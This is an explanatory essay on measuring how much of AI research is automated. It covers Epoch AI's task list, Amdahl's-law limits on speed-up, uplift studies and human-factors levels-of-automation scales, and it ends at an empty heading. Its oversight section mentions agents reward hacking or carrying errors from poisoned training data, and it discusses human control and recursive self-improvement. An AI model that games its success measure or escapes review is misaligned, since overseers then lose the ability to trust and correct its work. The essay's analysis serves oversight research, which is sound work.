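# Measuring how much of AI research is automated, with levels of automation from human factors

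## The AI research loop and what partial automation of it means

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work of building better AI systems. It runs in a cycle called the AI research loop. Researchers decide what to try, design an experiment, build the software and data for it, run it, analyse the results and report them to colleagues, who then decide what to try next. Until recently, people did every part of this work, with help from ordinary software. Agents now do a growing share of it. These are AI models that take many steps on their own, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. For example, a researcher can describe a change to a training program, leave an agent to write and test it, and read the result later.

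The leading companies are deliberately automating this work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. AI does some of the loop and people do the rest during the period between these two milestones, and how long that period will last is unknown.

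### One project through six phases

Identifying which part of AI research AI does requires a list of the parts. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, is a first attempt. It lists more than sixty tasks in six phases and rates how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. The list is modeled on O*NET, the database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. O*NET itself is too coarse for this purpose. Its entry for computer research scientists includes developing "solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

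Epoch AI's six phases are decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Suppose a team wants to know whether it can use sparse attention to train its next language model more cheaply without making the model worse. Language models rely on a mechanism called attention, which relates each word of a text to the other words and needs much more computation as texts get longer. Sparse attention relates each word to only some of the others. The example is realistic, since one of the eight researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention.

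Someone first has to decide that the idea deserves people and computing time that other projects also want. Researchers then design the test by deciding which words the model may skip, how large a model to use, and how much lost quality would make them reject the idea. In the build phase, engineers rewrite the attention code, debug it and prepare the data. They then run the experiment by training the altered model beside an unaltered one and scoring both. Epoch AI also includes in this phase the work of monitoring training runs and restoring them when they fail, maintaining large clusters of chips, and keeping the models that already serve customers online.

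If the altered model scores worse, the team has to work out whether sparse attention is a bad idea or somebody made a mistake in the code. One of Owen's interviewees raised this worry about agents, asking whether a researcher would be willing to conclude that a method doesn't work because an agent reported that it failed. Finally, the team writes up its findings, and whoever allocates computing time reads them before allocating the next batch. If the method works, it goes into the company's next model, which researchers then use on their next projects, often before the public can use it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes this internal use as established practice at the leading companies.

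The phases take very unequal amounts of time. Owen's interviewees thought hypotheses and planning were vital but fairly quick, while coding and debugging were just as important and much slower, even for senior people. Those interviews were in 2024, before agents did much of the coding. OpenAI now expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Any list of phases can also become outdated. Epoch AI concedes that future AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all, which a list based on human workflows would miss.

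### Partial closure

A loop is partly closed when AI carries out some of its stages, or passes work between some of them, without a human decision. In the sparse-attention project, an agent might write the code, launch the training run, notice that the run has crashed, fix the bug and start it again, all overnight. Work then passes between the build and run stages without a human decision, but the whole loop stays open because a person chose the project and will judge the result.

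Closure depends on where humans make decisions, which a count of AI-written code does not show. A team could use AI in all six phases and have no closure anywhere, if a person reads and approves every piece of work before it moves on. Another team might use AI less but have some closure because it lets the AI pass its own output to the next stage unread.

Full closure of the AI research loop is called recursive self-improvement. According to Scientific American, Anthropic uses the phrase to mean the point at which AI systems can design and build their own successors with little human input. Public debate tends to focus on that end state, and a company's own risk analysis can too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, criticized the reasoning on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, partly for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research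 substantially before fully automating it. If METR is right, measurement that begins only at full closure will begin too late to catch that speedup.

### Share of the work, speed of research, and control

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between how much of the work AI does, how fast AI progresses, and how well people still understand and control the process. Each can change while the others stay the same, though people often treat news about one as news about the others.

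Start with the share of work and the speed. One of Owen's interviewees guessed that a model able to carry out well-defined experiments, such as swapping in sparse attention, would automate 60% of the interviewee's working time. That sounds like an enormous acceleration, but a rule from computer science called Amdahl's law limits it. If AI takes over a fraction *p* of the time a project needs, and does that part *s* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

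1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *p* at 0.6 and AI working ten times as fast as a person, the project goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI were infinitely fast, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast, because the remaining 40% would still take as long as before. Another interviewee thought the same kind of task amounted to "hours or days in a multi-month project". If it takes three days out of sixty, automating it would make the project at most about 1.05 times as fast, which would be hard to notice.

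The formula assumes that the remaining work stays the same, which may not be true. Researchers who can code faster might run more experiments, or different ones. The formula still shows why the volume of output is a poor measure of speed. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Two is roughly the natural logarithm of eight. Kwa treats the code figure as evidence of a large effect, but his estimate is still far below eight.

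Kwa is estimating what is usually called uplift, which is how many times more work people do, or how many times faster they work, with AI than without it. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Because both groups had AI, this figure compares the newer model with the older one and doesn't measure uplift over working without AI. A 1.8-fold speed-up on one engineering task also doesn't mean that a laboratory makes discoveries 1.8 times as fast.

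Progress can also speed up for reasons other than automation, such as a company buying more chips or people finding a better method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Faster gains in capability therefore don't show by themselves that AI is doing more of the research.

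Human control is tied even more loosely to the share of work that AI does. Suppose two teams have agents that write the same amount of code, so AI does an equal share of the work in both. One team reads every change, and the other merges whatever passes the automatic tests. Both may move at a similar pace for some months, but a year later only the first team could explain its own training program.

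### Oversight needed, possible and achieved

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-written work for errors. They distinguish how much oversight the research needs (oversight demand), how much people can provide (oversight capacity) and how much they actually provide (oversight achieved). Capacity includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved.

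Suppose the agents on the sparse-attention project make forty changes to the training code in a week, and each needs a competent reader. The team has the people and the knowledge to read thirty, but a deadline is close and they read ten. Demand for oversight is then forty, capacity is thirty, and achievement is ten, which leaves a gap of thirty between demand and achievement. Hiring another engineer raises capacity but narrows the gap only if that engineer reads code. Real oversight is harder to count than this. Chan and colleagues avoid fixing an absolute level of demand, because people disagree about how much money or research speed to give up for oversight, and ask only what would raise or lower it.

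Chan and colleagues find reasons that automation could either widen or narrow the gap. It could narrow the gap because agents that take over routine coding leave researchers more time to check things. Agents also leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not tolerate. Automated research may produce better tools for oversight. And if AI systems make fewer mistakes than people, their work will need less checking. Chan and colleagues compare automation to high-level programming languages, which let developers write far more complex software than they could in assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor follows, and still have it behave more or less as they intended.

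However, agents produce more experiments, code and decisions than people do, and all of it needs review. They may make more errors than people, or errors that people find harder to spot, including those caused by poisoned training data or by reward hacking, where a model exploits the measure of success instead of doing the task. Companies may employ fewer researchers, leaving fewer people to check the work, and those who remain may lose the close knowledge of the code that comes from working on it. If progress speeds up, each decision carries higher stakes and people have less time to think about it. Chan and colleagues also worry that, with few researchers left, decisions about dangerous capabilities could rest with a handful of people whom hardly anyone else in society can check.

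The hopeful reasons carry less weight, because most of them raise the capacity for oversight, which closes the gap only if a company chooses to use it, while the extra volume of work arrives without anyone choosing it. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may spend the hours they save on making models more capable, which raises the demand for oversight. Participants in CSET's workshop accepted that researchers could in principle oversee AI's contributions closely, but expected oversight to decline in practice, since researchers already struggle to fully understand what today's systems produce and competition pushes companies to move fast.

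### Why companies and governments want the measurement

Several AI companies have written automated research into their safety frameworks, the policies that tie stronger safeguards to more capable models. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), one of Anthropic's thresholds applies when overall progress reaches, or seems likely to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. To check this threshold, the company has to measure the pace of progress and separate AI's contribution from that of extra computing power. Managers also need to know whether human reviewers are keeping up with what AI agents produce.

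Governments have little evidence to help them decide what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement, and where to set regulatory thresholds. Toner and colleagues describe the public evidence as patchy and almost wholly voluntary, because companies gain little from collecting it, regard much of it as commercially sensitive, and may prefer to release what suits investors. Even generous access does not solve this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let outside evaluators see internal data, then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. CSET's participants worry about being surprised by a large acceleration that happens inside a company and becomes visible only when the resulting systems start to act in the world. OpenAI says the law should require companies to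 publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

### Two readings of the same facts

At CSET's July 2025 workshop, people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society agreed that AI was already helping to build AI but disagreed about what this meant. To some observers, it looks like the early stage of the feedback loop that the computer scientist I. J. Good described in 1964, when he predicted that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". To others, it looks like ordinary tool use, similar to the move from machine code to modern programming languages or from paper to spreadsheets.

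The disagreement comes from different pictures of how research responds to automation. In the first, AI takes over an ever larger fraction of the work, the boost to productivity climbs from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then a hundredfold, and the progress already made helps to overcome each bottleneck. The second has the same automation, but progress fizzles out because research output does not rise enough to drive the next round of gains. Amdahl's law suggests a third, in which the stages that AI cannot do limit the overall pace. In the fourth, the "expanding pie", progress may be very fast but keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution. Rapid progress would then not settle the argument in favour of self-improvement, because people would remain central to the work.

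New data may not settle this disagreement either. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard in 2025. Sceptics saw a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress saw a lack of suitable software that would soon be fixed. People could also interpret a rising share of automated tasks differently, since a sceptic can reply that AI has simply taken the tasks that are easiest to specify and check. Evidence on particular stages of research is therefore valuable, above all on the deciding and judging that sceptics expect to remain hard to automate.

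In late 2026 AI does much of the coding at the leading laboratories, but OpenAI says people there still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. AI is weaker at judgment, and when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

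## Levels of automation in human factors research

Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5 resembles the levels of automation used in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in the field have rated the division of work between operator and computer since the 1970s. Before that, engineers mostly assigned each task entirely to either the person or the machine. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues drew up a well-known list of what each does better, to guide that choice. Levels of automation replaced the choice with a series of steps from fully manual to fully automatic work.

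### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known series of levels comes from research on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how a distant operator controls an undersea vehicle's arms and sensors for jobs such as searching for and recovering objects. They described ten ways for the operator and a computer to share a decision.

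| Level | What the computer does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a decision once the human hands it over | Makes the whole decision |
| 2 | Helps to list the options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Helps to list the options and recommends one | Chooses, and may ignore the recommendation |
| 4 | Picks an action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Picks an action and does it after approval | Approves or refuses |
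| 6 | Picks an action and announces it well before doing it | May stop it in time |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Reads the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only when its own rules call for it | Learns what the computer passes on |
| 10 | Also determines whether to do the job at all, and reports as at level 9 | Learns what the computer passes on |

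At level 5, the computer waits for the operator's approval before acting. At level 6, it acts unless the operator objects, so the action goes ahead even if the operator is out of the room. An operator at level 7 can no longer prevent the action but is always told about it afterward, and can correct the next one. From level 8 on, the computer doesn't routinely inform the operator, who may never know that it did anything without thinking to ask.

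Some neighbouring levels are hard to tell apart. At level 3 the computer recommends an action that the human may ignore, and at level 4 it picks an action that the human may decline to carry out. Two people watching the same operator could easily disagree about which level they saw.

The scale's wording has also changed over time. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reprinted in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), the computer narrows the options to a few at level 3, and the single recommendation has moved to level 4. At level 10, the computer acts entirely alone and ignores the human. A score of 3 therefore means little unless the person reporting it also says which version of the scale they used.

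### Four functions, each with its own level

Parasuraman and colleagues' 2000 model divides work into four functions, based on a simple account of how people process information. Its main change was to give each function its own level, instead of giving one level to the whole system. The 1978 scale mostly describes decisions, but a machine can also help people notice things, make sense of them and act on them.

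The first function is gathering information. At a low level, a machine might only point a radar dish where the operator wants it. At a higher level it sorts incoming data or highlights urgent items, and at a higher level still it filters the data, so the operator never sees some of it. The second function, analysing information, includes projecting a trend forward or combining several readings into one number. The ten levels best fit the third function, choosing an action. The last function is carrying out the action. Parasuraman and colleagues gave the example of a photocopier, whose user can sort and staple the pages by hand or have the machine do it.

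They also proposed a procedure for deciding how much to automate. A designer picks the functions to automate and sets a provisional level for each. The designer then predicts how those levels will affect people's workload, situation awareness, skills, and tendency to trust the machine too readily. If the predicted effects are bad, the designer changes the level and repeats the prediction. Once the effects are acceptable, the designer evaluates the design against a second set of criteria, above all the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors.

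Parasuraman and colleagues defined the risk of a decision as the probability of an error multiplied by its cost. Suppose a machine makes the wrong choice once in a thousand uses. If each error costs $100, the expected loss is ten cents per use, and few people would want to approve every choice by hand. If each error costs $10 million, the expected loss is $10,000 per use, which would pay for a lot of human checking. For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues accepted high levels of automation in gathering and analysing information if it was reliable, but wanted much lower levels for high-risk decisions, except in emergencies that leave the operator no time to respond.

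The procedure depends on predictions about human performance and doesn't compute a correct level. Much of the later dispute is about whether anyone can make those predictions.

### Endsley and Kaber's scheme

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, wanted intermediate levels of automation that would keep operators involved in the work, so that they would understand the situation and be able to take over. Their scheme also has ten levels, but defines each by who performs four roles: monitoring the system, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it.

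| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
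| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The same level number means different things in the two schemes. At level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, the computer does the whole job and tells the human afterwards, while at level 7 of Endsley and Kaber's 1999 scheme, the human still makes the selection, but only from a list the computer supplies. The 1999 scheme shows more clearly who does each piece of work, but it has no levels for whether the human is told about that work, which the top levels of the 1978 scale cover.

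The order of the levels in the table also depends on a judgment about which roles matter more, because in three of the nine steps the computer does more of one role and less of another. From level 3 to level 4, it starts to share in generating options but no longer does all of the implementing. From level 6 to level 7, it takes over generating options but loses its part in selecting. From level 7 to level 8, it takes over selecting, but the human regains a part in generating options.

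Endsley later used a shorter scale in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*. Its five steps run from fully manual through implementation aiding, decision aiding and supervisory control to full automation. The level is only one of the choices the paper describes, along with which function to automate and when.

### Scoring a collision warning

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that protects them from mid-air collisions. It queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and works out how soon each could come dangerously close. It first issues a traffic advisory, which alerts the pilots to the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. On most aircraft a pilot then flies the manoeuvre by hand. Some Airbus aircraft have an autopilot mode that flies it, which the pilots can disconnect.

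The table scores each situation on the four functions, using the 1978 levels for the choice of action and plain words for the rest.

| Function | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory, flown by pilot | Resolution advisory, flown by autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: transponder queries, with pilots also looking outside | High | High |
| Analysing it | High: computes time to closest approach | High | High |
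| Choosing an action | Level 1: no action proposed | Level 4: one action picked, pilot carries it out | Level 7: starts without approval, pilots informed |
| Carrying it out | Manual | Manual | Automatic |

The last two columns can describe the same software, data and instruction to climb, and differ only in how the work is divided between people and the machine. A level of automation therefore describes how much of the work the machine does, not how capable it is, so a more capable machine moves up the scale only when people let it do more.

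The scores for choosing an action don't fit the scale exactly. The autopilot begins the climb without waiting for approval, which fits level 7, but a pilot can still stop it partway, which is closer to the veto at level 6. The 1978 scale has no level for an action that a human can interrupt after it starts. The score of 4 also overstates the pilot's freedom to decide. Although the equipment leaves the decision to the pilot, the rules remove most of that choice, and airlines train their crews to follow a resolution advisory promptly.

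### Degree of automation

Four scores describe a system better than one, but they make it harder to compare two systems. Christopher Wickens, who co-developed the four-function model, and colleagues therefore combined the four scores into a single measure, the degree of automation. It rises when any function moves to a higher level or when automation extends to a later function. Other things being equal, a machine that chooses the action has a higher degree of automation than one that only analyses the data.

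Some comparisons are easy. Write each system as a list of four levels (*g*, *a*, *c*, *e*), for gathering, analysing, choosing and executing. System X clearly has a higher degree than system Y if

*g*(X) ≥ *g*(Y), *a*(X) ≥ *a*(Y), *c*(X) ≥ *c*(Y) and *e*(X) ≥ *e*(Y),

with at least one of the four strictly greater. The autopilot version of the collision system passes this test against the version that a pilot flies, since it scores the same on the first two functions and higher on the other two.

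Other pairs fail the test in both directions. One system might filter and interpret all the data but leave the decision to a person, while another shows raw data but acts by itself when a reading crosses a limit. The rule that later functions count for more ranks the second system higher. But it doesn't specify how many extra levels of automation in analysis would make up for one level in choice, so the ranking of such pairs is partly a convention.

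### Criticism from the Pentagon's advisers

The strongest official criticism came from a Defense Science Board task force advising the US Secretary of Defense. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the task force reviewed many military studies of "levels of autonomy" for drones and other unmanned vehicles and told the Department of Defense to abandon the idea. It found that the armed services, and even groups within one service, had spent time and money debating competing definitions.

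According to the Defense Science Board, designers misread Thomas Sheridan's levels of automation, which were a vocabulary for describing how a human and a machine are interacting at a given moment of a mission. Program offices turned them into a development roadmap, in which each level was a harder milestone than the last and a finished vehicle would operate at one level throughout.

On a real mission, a drone carries out several functions at once, and people may closely control one while delegating another, so the drone can be at more than one level at the same time. The division of control between people and the drone also changes as the mission moves from launch to flight to landing, or when something goes wrong. The task force thought that roadmaps built on levels drew programmers' attention to the machine and away from the people working with it. The resulting systems performed poorly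 in unexpected situations and needed extra staff to compensate.

In the same report, the task force complained that the military was underusing proven automated functions such as automatic take-off and landing. Instead of levels, it proposed that designers state which cognitive functions they assign to the computer and which to a person, for each phase of a mission and each rank of user, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander. Designers would also have to examine trade-offs, such as whether better performance in expected conditions makes the system more brittle in unexpected ones.

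These objections are strong against giving a whole system one number, but much weaker against scoring each function separately at each moment, which is close to what the task force recommended. It was criticizing a method of planning and buying equipment, whereas measuring what people and machines already do is closer to the use the task force says Sheridan intended.

### The dispute among human factors researchers

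David Kaber, who devised the 1999 scheme with Mica Endsley, also questioned the assumptions behind such frameworks in a 2018 article. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Kaber worried that experiments on levels gave inconsistent results and that models based on human information processing might not describe how operators behave in complex systems. He thought a description of a level is of little use to designers if nobody can connect it to observed performance.

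In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), Kaber nevertheless proposed fixing the levels by describing in more detail how people respond at each one, including their performance, workload and situation awareness when things go well and when they don't. His example was the six-level scale for automated cars, from no automation to full automation, published by SAE International, an engineering standards body.

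Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study and design control systems for nuclear plants, thought the repair would fail. Predicting human performance from a level of automation requires large amounts of data for each kind of system, and they quote the researcher Harold Price, who judged in 1985 that such data did not exist and probably never would. More than thirty years later, they saw little change, and they doubted that finer levels would give better predictions than coarse ones. They also cite experiments with professional operators, including their own.

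Jamieson and Skraaning add examples of practitioners who tried levels and gave them up. A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had begun with rigid definitions of levels for their cockpits. After using them, the airlines concluded that cockpit automation doesn't fit the single scale these definitions relied on, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately and in many combinations. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

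The oil industry had a similar experience. Over five or six meetings, a technical group on automated drilling had reviewed the levels of automation proposed by Sheridan and Verplank and those proposed by Endsley and Kaber. At a workshop in 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the drilling company Schlumberger, asked whether anyone present found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. The response at one workshop is weak evidence. The airline case is stronger because it involved several companies with operating experience and showed a specific fault, which is that independent features do not form a single order.

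Jamieson and Skraaning report the same difficulty in process plants, where controllers, safety protections and automatic scripts overlap so much that assigning a level to the whole arrangement is speculative. This is a problem for measurement as well as design, because statistical methods can't correct scores that raters have largely guessed.

### What the defenders replied

Kaber defended levels partly on practical grounds, according to Jamieson and Skraaning. He argued that levels are handy and that designers should not discard the best tool they have before a replacement exists. He also cited the SAE scale as a sign that engineers find levels useful. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a tool that predicts poorly isn't handy in safety-critical work, and that lacking an alternative is no reason to ignore evidence against the one in use. They also noted that the SAE scale leaves out automatic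 emergency braking. A car's level therefore doesn't reflect whether it can brake by itself in an emergency, which is a problem for anyone using the level to judge how much of the driving the machine does.

Wickens (2017) defended the underlying model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. According to Kaber, who later summarized the replies, these revisions were also meant to account for human responses that change abruptly between levels. Endsley also held that levels were useful, but as one variable in a broader model that includes interface design and how people and automation interact.

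Other replies conceded more. Christopher Miller thought that dividing a complicated interaction into discrete levels could isolate some causes of human performance, but would leave out details that designers need. Sheridan, who helped create the original scale, doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science of design. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as expecting it to remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

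Two of the criticisms in Kaber's summary support using levels to measure automation. Mary Cummings said that levels have no use in design beyond classifying systems. Neelam Naikar objected that they describe who does what, when a designer needs to know who *can* do what. A measurement of automation has to classify the current division of work, and a scale can be valid for that purpose even if it fails to predict how well the operators will perform.

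### What a measurement needs from the scales

The airlines' experience and the Pentagon task force's objections are both reasons not to give a whole system a single score. A usable measurement covers one function of one task over a stated period, and is repeated if the division of work changes. It also records what happened in use, because a pilot who has the authority to reject an advisory but never does so is in a different position from one who regularly rejects bad ones, even though their equipment has the same level of automation.

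Raters also need events that they can observe. They can check logs or watch the work to see whether a person approved an action before it began, had a real chance to stop it, or received a report afterwards. Levels 3 and 4 of the 1978 scale are much harder to tell apart by observation, and a measurement loses little by merging them. The 1978 scale puts approval and reporting in one sequence, but it is better to record them separately because they can vary independently. For example, one machine might allow a veto and keep no record of what it then did, while another allows no veto and reports everything.

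At best, the levels are ordinal, meaning that higher levels involve more automation but the steps between them are not necessarily equal. The step from level 5 to level 6, where the computer no longer needs approval to act, may matter far more than the step from 4 to 5. In a system that mixes several functions, even the order can be wrong, as the three doubtful steps in Endsley and Kaber's table show.

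Averaging levels is unsound because the numbers only give their order. Suppose control room A has one task at level 2 and another at level 8, for an average of 5, and control room B has tasks at levels 4 and 5, for an average of 4.5. A looks more automated. If the levels are renumbered in the same order, so that 2 becomes 1, 4 becomes 5, 5 becomes 6, and 8 stays 8, A's average is 4.5 and B's is 5.5. The ranking has reversed, although nothing in either control room has changed. Averaging across the four functions is even less sound, because levels of information gathering and levels of choice have no common unit.

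Counts stay the same however the levels are numbered. For example, the computer acts without asking in half of A's tasks and none of B's. With an odd number of tasks, the median also stays with the same task under any renumbering that keeps the order. Rank correlations are legitimate too, because they use only the order of the scores. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a review that used one to relate degree of automation to human performance across 18 experiments, though they had doubts about how the reviewers had ranked the systems. A true average requires a measure with a real unit, such as the minutes of human work that each task still takes.

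## Scoring research tasks by stage and level

Rating the automation of AI research requires a list of tasks and a scale to rate them on. Epoch AI's list of June 2026, by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, provides a first version of both. They argue that forecasters mostly extrapolate whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power or time horizons, which misses much of what researchers do. For example, a model that can fine-tune a small language model in a test may not be able to coordinate five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. With a list of tasks, people could see which parts of the job a rising test score covers.

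### How Epoch AI divided up the work

The tasks come from published literature and the authors' own brainstorming. Each of the six phases has subcategories, such as monitoring runs in the run phase, and each subcategory contains tasks. Each phase also has inputs and outputs. For the run phase, the inputs might be a benchmark and its supporting software, and the output might be a set of final results.

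The Epoch AI authors split a task whenever they thought AI might automate its parts at very different times. Under this rule, reading a failed run's error log and deciding whether to abandon the run would be separate tasks. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 gave some reason to expect such differences, since they considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The Epoch AI authors also tried to divide work that calls for research "taste" more finely, because people disagree about how well AI can do it. One example is deciding whether to scale up a new recipe for post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable product.

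They also considered arranging the list by the usual stages of a model's development, which are pre-training, post-training and inference (running the finished model). They rejected this because some tasks, such as writing experiment code, would appear under several stages and others under none.

The ratings from 0 to 5 have the following meanings.

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
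| 0. Not used | Nothing useful | All the work |
| 1. Marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The same work in the same way |
| 2. Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work, and review everything |
| 3. Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| 4. Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
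| 5. Autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

An engineer on the sparse-attention project who occasionally asks a chatbot to explain an error message is using AI at level 1. If an agent rewrites the attention code from a one-paragraph request, and the engineer corrects it along the way and approves the result, the task is at level 4.

The authors call their ratings quite subjective and suggest that internal benchmarks could provide better ones. They expect to have missed some tasks and described others wrongly, and they ask AI researchers for corrections. Epoch AI published the list in a newsletter whose posts represent their authors' views and not necessarily the organization's.

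Some tasks may disappear, which is a harder problem. Researchers write memos to summarize their main findings for colleagues, but AI systems that share information in other ways might not need memos. If the memo stayed on the list with a low rating, it would look like work that AI still can't do, when nobody needs it any more. New tasks may also appear, and nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over before progress sped up sharply. OpenAI has nevertheless used the list to measure its own research.

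### Three other scales

Other researchers have written scales for automated science or for agents in general. Takahashi, in *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation*, defines seven levels of scientific AI by what people still have to supply. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of systems that automate parts of science, bases its five levels on who controls, carries out, validates and answers for the work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user.

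| Level | What people must supply (Takahashi) | Who leads and who checks (AutoResearch) | The user's role (Feng) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program | People do and check everything | – |
| 1 | The possible answers and a way to score them, for problems a computer can solve internally, such as Go | People lead, with AI help on limited tasks | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
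| 2 | The range to search and a way to score results, where scoring takes real experiments | AI carries out substantial parts, and people verify them | Collaborator: plans and works alongside the agent |
| 3 | The form of the hypotheses, a way to build the first model, and a measure of useful information | AI leads, and people supervise and handle exceptions | Consultant: gives feedback and preferences |
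| 4 | The object of study and a measure of useful information | AI completes research without routine human involvement | Approver: resolves blockers and signs off on important actions |
| 5 | The purpose of the research | – | Observer: can watch, or switch everything off |
| 6 | Nothing | – | – |

A system can score high on one of these scales and low on another. The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, proposes ideas for machine-learning research, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper. Takahashi puts it at level 4 out of 6 within the narrow area of improving well-defined performance scores through computer experiments, because it can express hypotheses freely in ordinary language. *AutoResearch AI* puts it at level 2 out of 4, because people still have to judge whether its results are valid and new. Both placements are reasonable, since Takahashi's levels depend on what people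 provide at the start, while those in *AutoResearch AI* depend on what people have to check along the way and at the end.

A system at a low level can still be fast and useful. Takahashi describes a robot at the University of Liverpool that ran 700 experiments in seven days and found a better photocatalyst, a material that uses light to drive a chemical reaction. It searched about a thousand times as fast as a human scientist, but it is at level 2 because people set the range of the search and the score to maximize. Takahashi deliberately leaves the difficulty of the problem out of the scale. The same technology might therefore reach level 4 on trivial problems and only level 2 on complex ones, so anyone rating a system has to specify the kind of problem the rating covers. Takahashi concedes that the number and order of the middle levels are partly arbitrary and should depend on what the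 scale is for.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. They illustrate this with a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, keeping the model, its tools and the request the same and changing only the user's role. As an operator, the user plans the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports. As an approver, the user can see the agent's plan but doesn't have to comment on it, and hears from the agent mainly when it needs a password or a sign-off. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of agents that organizations build for themselves, has adopted Feng and colleagues' five levels.

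Feng and colleagues also sketch a way to measure the level by experiment. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a user then helps it more in each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level. This would replace opinion with evidence, but it partly undoes the separation between autonomy and capability, because an agent that could do every task alone would score 5 even if its developers had built it to ask permission at every step. A record of what users did is better evidence of who makes the decisions in a laboratory than a test of what the agent could have done without them.

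### One number for two things

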